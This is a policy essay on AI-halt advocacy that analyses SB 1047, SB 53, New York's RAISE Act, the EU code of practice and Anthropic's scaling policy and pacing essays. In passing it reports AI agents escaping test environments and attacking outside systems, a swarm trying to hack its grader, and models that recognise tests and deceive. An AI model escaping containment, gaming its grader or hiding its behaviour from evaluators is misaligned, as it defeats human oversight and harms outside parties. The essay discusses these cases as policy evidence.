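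The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the bill's 20 March version, which was the most useful one for a halt advocate. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with similar abilities. Before training such a model, a company had to decide whether it could rule out certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A company that couldn't rule them out could still train the model, but only with safeguards that included a way to shut it down. If an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, the company could not start training. A similar rule applied before release. If a model caused harm or was about to, the state attorney general could ask a court to order its shutdown or deletion.

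Even this draft would have required far less than MIRI proposes. It would have covered only models above a threshold a hundred times higher than the cap in MIRI's proposed treaty, plus smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones.

By June the bill no longer prohibited companies from beginning dangerous training. Instead, they had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" they would not produce a dangerous model. Other parts became stricter, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee removed an exemption for companies that certified their models as harmless before training them. It also replaced a requirement to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably meant only that companies had to try their best, with a plain prohibition. From 2028 companies would need a certificate from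 an outside auditor. The committee stressed that the bill did not set up a licensing system or ban models above a computing threshold. EFF, which had promised not to oppose the wiretap bill in 1994, this time registered its position as "support if amended", which left it free to withdraw.

Wiener made the last large round of changes in August, after months of objections from companies and academics. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill lost its new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The state could fine a company only if its violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Companies had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and had to specify their tests before release instead of before training. The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, though a court could still issue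 an injunction. One change helped the public by requiring companies to publish their safety protocols instead of only sending them to the regulator.

The bill that reached Governor Newsom still banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing disaster. Concessions made in August had helped to win over Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* reports that supporters by then included Anthropic, Elon Musk and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times, while OpenAI, Meta and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Nearly 80% of voters supported it in a YouGov poll, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre, 2024), the head of the Future of Life Institute blamed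 "furious lobbying" and called for new laws at every level of government.

### Would blunter words have helped?

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, recalls advising friends who had helped draft SB 1047 to state much more openly that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this would take strong, enforceable regulations. They did not take the advice. After the veto, one of them told him that his advice had proved "dead wrong". The friend thought that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

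Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI rules as something that would help China or the biggest companies. He concluded that they had never understood the bill as an attempt to prevent extinction. He didn't blame them, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual reports. He thinks listeners notice this mismatch and become suspicious.

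Soares and his friend each found the veto consistent with what they already believed, so Soares concedes that it couldn't settle the matter. The legislative papers weaken his case a little. The Assembly committee's analysis began with a letter in which AI company employees warned of "human extinction", and the Center for AI Safety had quoted a similar warning to senators. Legislators had read about extinction and passed the bill anyway. Soares also understates SB 1047 when he describes it as more or less a demand for annual reports, since it would have banned some releases.

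Soares's better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. The friend admitted surprise but still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also easier than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares was writing, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. The bills that Sobel, Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 show that some politicians will now publicly propose a ban, although no legislature has passed one.

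### SB 53 and the clauses it lost

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office said the law would build public trust while "continuing to spur innovation" (Governor of California, 2025).

The law applies most strictly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and give the state confidential summaries of the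 risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on these dangers can warn the authorities without losing their jobs.

The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, including any promise in it to stop training under certain conditions. But the company can rewrite the framework to remove that promise before it continues training, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

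California's SB 53 was stronger a few weeks before it passed. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped the outside audits that were due to start in 2030, removed protections for contractors who blow the whistle, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law defines large companies as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the new maximum is less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue.

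Legislators also added a clause that stops Californian cities and counties from regulating frontier models. That matters to halt advocates because a local council paused recombinant DNA research in Cambridge in 1976.

The committee's list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, along with Anthropic, trade unions and parents' groups. It does not include PauseAI or MIRI. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the late changes, so the two halt groups on the list may have endorsed a stronger bill than the one that passed. A group could avoid this problem by naming the clauses its support depends on.

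### New York takes California's text

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to undergo a yearly outside audit. The bill was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

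In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Salib (2025) urged people who worry about AI disasters to accept the state AI safety law. Some commentators agreed that such a law was necessary but objected to its vague terms, weak enforcement and the lack of a national standard. Salib replied that almost any law has vague terms and an underfunded regulator. He argued that rejecting this one would lead to no law at all, rather than a better one, while AI kept improving. The Trump administration opposed safety rules, and Congress was discussing a ban on state AI laws.

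A halt advocate could use the same reasoning to support a law that falls far short of a halt. But people who always prefer a weak law to none are easy to bargain with once the other side knows it, and Governor Kathy Hochul could use that to her advantage. She had the power to veto the bill, and began negotiations by offering a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened a veto if she didn't get it. The sponsors could accept most of it or risk getting no law, and they accepted.

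Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed rewrite in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two. The rewrite dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the audits and the special protection for whistleblowers. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. They also gained an office with the power to write further rules, and a requirement that large developers file a statement of who owns them before they develop or run a frontier model in the state. This is a register rather than a licence, since a company only has to file the statement and pay a fee, but New York could use it to identify those developers if it ever wanted to enforce a halt.

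| Bill | What its backers wanted | What became law | Can anyone use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | No training or release of models with an unreasonable risk of disaster; shutdown by court order | Nothing | No |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans, outside audits, fines of up to $10 million | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, fines of up to $1 million | No |
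| RAISE Act, New York, 2025–26 | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of disaster; yearly outside audits; fines of up to $30 million | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, a register of large developers, fines of up to $3 million | No |

Lawmakers have begun to enact some of what the two states dropped. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires yearly audits, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). In September Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for organisations that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors, who do not have to register until 2029. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

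### The case for a conditional halt

Some people who fear advanced AI think an immediate halt would be a mistake but a conditional one would not. They expect a conditional halt to attract far more support, because almost everybody can agree that a company should not build a system that is very likely to cause a disaster. The argument is then about which systems those are. A conditional halt also stops nobody until a model fails a test, whereas a ban on models stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped work that companies were already doing.

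They also think a later pause would be more useful. Researchers would have more capable models to study and would have learned from the problems of earlier ones. If the pause began because a model had done something frightening in a test, the public would probably support it for longer.

Supporters of an immediate halt have a good argument about timing. Treaties and laws take years, so governments have to agree on the condition for a halt long before any company meets it, and some supporters think dangerous models are only a year or two away. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so companies may pass the point where they should have stopped without anybody knowing. Defenders of conditional halts would address this by leaving a wide margin, for instance by requiring a company to stop once its model could do even a small part of what it needs to copy itself to other computers and keep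 running there.

In opposing SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce raised a different problem. It argued that companies can't test a model that doesn't exist, so requiring proof of safety before training "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The Chamber exaggerated, because a company without proof could still have trained its model under safeguards. But the problem is real, and Wiener responded in August by moving the specific tests from before training to before release. Testing before release addresses the worry that criminals will use a model, but most halt advocates fear that a model could escape its makers' control while they are still training it or using it privately. To address that fear, a condition would have to apply during training, with tests at fixed points and a duty to stop after a bad result.

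Experience in California and New York only partly supports the claim that conditional halts are easier to win. California's Senate passed a version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to one, and New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases, so many legislators were willing to vote for a conditional halt. However, neither proposal got past the state's governor. The industry fought the possibility of a halt about as hard as one would expect it to fight an actual one.

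### Newsom changes his mind

On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations that go well beyond SB 53 and in some ways beyond SB 1047. The state would set safety standards that all AI companies must follow. Independent testers would check models during training and before and after release. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

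That cap would halt one class of AI development, and is close to ControlAI's demand for a ban on AI that automates AI research. Its effect would depend on how officials used the power, since they could set a generous cap or none. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to adopt them.

His office attributed the change to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and attacked outside systems, and to companies' plans to have AI build AI. It consulted four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. None of the four represented a halt group. The models' behavior therefore led California to recommend a shutdown power, two years after its governor had vetoed a bill that began with one. Halt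 advocates had predicted such incidents, and their predictions may have made officials readier to believe that more would follow, but the announcement doesn't mention the advocates.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly those that could harm large numbers of people, but it says little about how. In September 2024, thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting a code of practice to fill in the details, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for companies to show that they obey the Act.

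Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that worked on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and after the code was finished he backed a prohibition on superintelligence. He is the clearest example of someone with such views helping to draft official AI rules rather than only commenting on them.

The list of dangers that companies must always assess changed from draft to draft, but loss of control, the danger that most worries halt advocates, stayed on it throughout. The first draft, of November 2024, also included automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed only four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights moved to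 a list that companies could merely consider, a setback for human rights groups. In the final text, the ability to automate AI research is one of the capabilities companies should look at when they assess other dangers.

The final safety chapter also contains a conditional halt. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must also have outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. But each company defines "acceptable" and decides whether it has met that definition. The Act goes further by letting the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Europe is therefore the only place discussed here where an official can already stop a frontier model. That power comes from the Act, which legislators passed before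 drafting of the code began.

Campaigners complained throughout that companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The two groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

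Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the talks on the European AI Code of Practice on 2 April 2025, and the experts finished the code without it. It left because of the industry's "overwhelming influence" and the lack of protection for the right to information, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. The week before, members of the four largest groups in the European Parliament's majority had complained that the code was becoming weaker, according to Eunews (2025). In a joint letter described in the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025), organisations of journalists, translators and writers called the third draft "toxic" but did not announce that they were leaving. Reporters Without Borders does not want a halt to AI, so its departure is weak evidence of how halt advocates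 would have fared.

The code appeared on 10 July 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, industry groups still found it too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the experts had deferred to the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused and remained bound only by the Act.

### Comments to the White House and a briefing for Westminster

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and received more than 10,000 replies, including some from MIRI and PauseAI. The plan, published that July as *Winning the Race*, set no limit on training. It aimed to speed up AI development and discouraged states from regulating it.

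It did recommend a few measures that a halt advocate could use: research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and ways of verifying where exported chips are. Verifying chip locations would help enforce a treaty like MIRI's, but politicians who wanted to keep American chips out of China had also asked for it, and they had much more influence with the Trump administration. There is no sign that the two groups' comments gained anything the government did not already want.

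In January 2026, PauseAI's British branch wrote directly to politicians, comparing the European, Californian and New York laws in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026). The branch found that the two American laws let companies assess themselves and provide no way to halt a model that is causing harm. It asked Britain to do better by having the AI Security Institute evaluate every model before release, "with power to delay/block".

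The briefing's recommendations do not mention PauseAI's proposed treaty to stop frontier training. The group still wanted a pause, and marched for one a month later, but an MP could adopt everything in the briefing and want the technology built. Britain had no such law by December 2026. In November, Burnham's government offered to discuss standards that cover disclosure and independent checks, both of which the briefing requested, but the standards give nobody the power to block a release.

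### Who can take the credit?

SB 53 would almost certainly have passed without support from the groups that want a halt. The governor's experts had recommended its approach, Anthropic endorsed it, and the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory were two of more than 50 supporters. In New York, the sponsors saved the 72-hour deadline by negotiating with Hochul.

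The groups' earlier contribution is harder to judge. Newsom convened his experts because he had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 came out of their report, so whoever made SB 1047 possible deserves part of the credit for the later law. The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 after collecting hundreds of experts' signatures on a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. MIRI had been giving similar warnings for two decades, and the pause letter had put them on front pages. Nobody can say whether a state senator would have taken up the subject in 2024 without these efforts. By then, ChatGPT had also made AI a political issue, and legislators were working on dozens of other AI bills.

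Bengio had more direct influence than any of these groups, but it is unclear how different the code would have been without him. The AI Act's preamble already mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, and any competent drafter would probably have included it in the code. He is more likely to have influenced details, such as when outsiders must evaluate a model. Twelve other experts and about 1,000 participants also worked on the text, and the drafts don't record who asked for what.

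Supporting safety rules does not seem to have stopped the groups from calling for a halt. The Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence less than a month after Newsom signed SB 53, and Bengio supported it three months after finishing the code. Neither had promised to stop campaigning. If halt groups want outsiders to be able to judge their influence, they could publish their proposed amendments before legislators start to negotiate, so that anyone could compare them with the final law.

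## Should they endorse AI companies' own safety commitments and slowdown plans?

AI companies wrote their own safety rules before any legislature wrote rules for them. A company can adopt or drop such a rule without a vote, so a halt group that praises one is relying on the company to keep it as well as on the text itself. Halt advocates had to decide whether to take that risk in 2023, when Anthropic published a policy that included a promise to pause, and again in 2026, when its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

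### A promise to pause

The first safety framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, needed stronger protection against misuse and theft than one that could not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key sentence, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Anthropic described the safeguards for the lower levels in detail but left those for the higher levels largely blank.

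Holden Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. He was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was not neutral. But he was not enthusiastic about building AI quickly. In 2023 he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers stayed roughly on course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making general AI more capable and stop producing more of the chips used to train it.

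He was unsure about campaigning for that pause because he thought the campaign might produce a worse one. One country might stop while its researchers moved abroad. A ban might cover large training runs but not better algorithms, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. Or the rules might rely so heavily on companies' honesty that cautious people left the field to careless ones. He thought scaling policies could win over people who doubted the danger. He thought the most valuable step was simply agreeing that the world had to prepare for a pause, because people could revise the conditions later.

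Connor Leahy and Gabe attacked this approach in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy co-founded the AI company Conjecture and now runs ControlAI's American work. The two had met many people who thought AI progress should stop but publicly asked for less because a stop seemed infeasible, and they called this lying for personal gain. They also complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, the research group that METR grew out of, had described its own proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a stop, people told them they were a minority even among those who worried about AI.

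The charge of lying was too strong. One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided she doesn't hide that she would prefer $20. Karnofsky meets that condition. But the complaint about the middle ground applies even when a policy's supporters are honest, because once a company has published a policy between a halt and no rules, its leaders can call the halt extreme. The experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation also lend this complaint some support.

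Karnofsky had seen this danger, and he answered that legislators would treat the companies' rules as a minimum if the public wanted strict laws, and that the rules would be much better than nothing if it didn't. He disliked the idea of fighting an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution.

A halt group would have gained very little by endorsing the policy in 2023. Anthropic had already published the text, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months without encouragement from such groups. Anthropic would have gained more, because it could have told legislators that even its opponents thought it was building frontier models responsibly.

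### How the promise ended

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they hadn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer studies did not show that the risk was high, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that American politics had turned towards competition and economic growth, and that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

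The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on. It also adds reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out measures that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. He could cite one partial success, in that the old policy had pushed Anthropic to build filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological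 weapons. He believed the filters would otherwise have been less robust.

He thought the higher levels would have done harm. Anthropic's leaders considered it reasonably likely that their models would reach those levels within two years, and he saw no way to secure them by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. He thought a company that stopped alone, on ambiguous evidence, would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise.

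In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

In 2023, METR had described a more candid way for a company to keep scaling. The company might continue if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, but it should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. That admission could have been worth more to a halt advocate than the rest of the policy, because ministers would have found it very hard to ignore. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which it might have had to make such an admission. Karnofsky did not think the models of February 2026 posed a high catastrophic risk, so in his view there was nothing to admit.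 He now considers METR's wording too strong.

The policy failed as a conditional halt because nobody could be certain whether a model had met the condition, and Anthropic itself decided how to handle that uncertainty. It erred on the side of caution and added the safeguards at the level where it could manage them, but changed the policy at the levels where it couldn't. Under California's nuclear law, by contrast, the halt continues until officials are sure there is a way to dispose of the waste.

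A halt group that had endorsed the 2023 policy could have withdrawn its support in February 2026, and journalists would have been interested. But for nearly two and a half years before that, legislators, several of whom were writing AI laws, would have heard that a known opponent approved of the policy.

### Holding Google to its word

People who never endorsed a company's promise can still use it against the company. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies pledged to assess the dangers of their frontier models and to be open about how they did so, including what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report. It called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later.

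PauseAI accused Google of breaking the pledge. PauseAI supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The pledge set no deadline for publishing a report, which made the accusation hard to prove, and nobody had the power to fine Google for being late.

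Still, the campaign won support for a protest group's complaint from 60 legislators, most of whom would probably not have signed a demand to stop training frontier models. They only had to agree that a company should keep its promise. PauseAI had not praised the pledge in 2024, so it had nothing to take back. The drawback is that such a campaign treats safety reports as what matters. Google could publish every report on time, fully satisfy the letter, and begin training a more powerful model the next day.

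### Pacing without pausing

By 2026 some of the people building frontier AI were asking for a way to slow down. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development, in a passage included in IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). In July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

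In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

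He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

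He wrote that none of this meant halting training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent it. That is a fair point about research, but the people who wanted a pause in 2023 also wanted time for governments to prepare, and governments could have used that time however simple the models were.

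On 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is a kind of conditional commitment to halt, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

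The essay also outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait considerably. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

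Amodei announced two voluntary measures related to the pace of development. First, Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he said no incident had prompted the delay. Second, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

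### What the waiting would achieve

Two groups of forecasters estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

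| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | 126 days to superintelligence |

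The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and both sets come from one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly postpones the danger. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice something for safety, but a halt advocate who praised it as a slowdown would be praising a slowdown of about three days.

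Halt advocates could gain more by helping to define the agency's power to extend the proposed law's waiting period than by arguing about the initial 60 days. Amodei wants pacing to gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days, so gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days. The true figure would probably be higher, because the delay gained per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer (it is 2.6 days for a 14-day wait). An agency with the power to extend the wait could choose 174 days, or it could refuse to end the wait until somebody showed that the model was safe to use. The second choice would halt the use of the newest models to build better ones, which is close to one of ControlAI's demands.

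### From a welcome to a refusal

The politicians who had sponsored state laws on frontier AI were the most favourable to an industry agreement, and they had asked for one before Amodei did. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let outsiders verify it. Scott Wiener of California also signed. The signatories expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the framework as a substitute for laws. They did not want to end frontier development, so they risked little by asking for the framework.

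According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, other major developers supported Amodei's September essay, while policymakers had mixed reactions.

The AI Futures Project considered the November plan a step in the right direction but "not far enough". Lifland supported risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thought the government should be able to block training. But he expected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international deal. He thought American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. His response is a good model for a halt advocate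 who wants to back parts of a plan, because he named the measures he supported, quantified what they would achieve, and said in the same text that he would rather have a pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to regulate frontier AI and that companies should remain liable. But he rejected the strategy behind the essay, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this strategy, Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thought the safety gains did not justify the speedup, because he considered even the best current practices badly inadequate.

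The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström saw almost nothing to welcome. After the September essay, he compared AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and that nothing improved during each 14-day wait. Anthropic would then have delayed the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the delay would be less than half of that.

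Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. The main argument against this is Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf, though he accepts that a company might one day do best to pause alone to sound the alarm. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that a one-sided pause would still help, at least if a whole country paused, because other countries would no longer have American research to copy and would take longer to make the same discoveries. How much a single company's pause would achieve depends on how close its rivals are, and by Amodei's account they are close.

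Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objected more to who wrote the plan than to its speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals all benefited Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf argued that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and that if the AI industry pays them well, they will depend on it. He was writing about the September essay. The November plan partly addresses his objections by asking the government to make every company accept evaluators, but evaluators could still be tempted by better-paid jobs.

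### The halt groups sign against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, organised the harshest response. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement* and an accompanying piece, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The last charge omits Anthropic's support for SB 53.

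The leaders of the main groups calling for a halt signed. They include Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global, Elmore, Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 Leahy attacked scaling policies as cover for the race to build AI. He has now signed a text that faults Anthropic for weakening "safety pledges". These positions are consistent, because a promise he already thought inadequate became worse when the company removed its strictest part.

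An endorsement would have been worth a great deal to Anthropic that autumn. Amodei writes that many of the company's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and investors were deciding what a "safe" AI company was worth. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. If PauseAI had praised the September essay and then withdrawn its praise in December because 14 days was too short, Anthropic would have kept whatever money and staff the praise had helped attract. PauseAI would have got a promise about embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already made to everybody.

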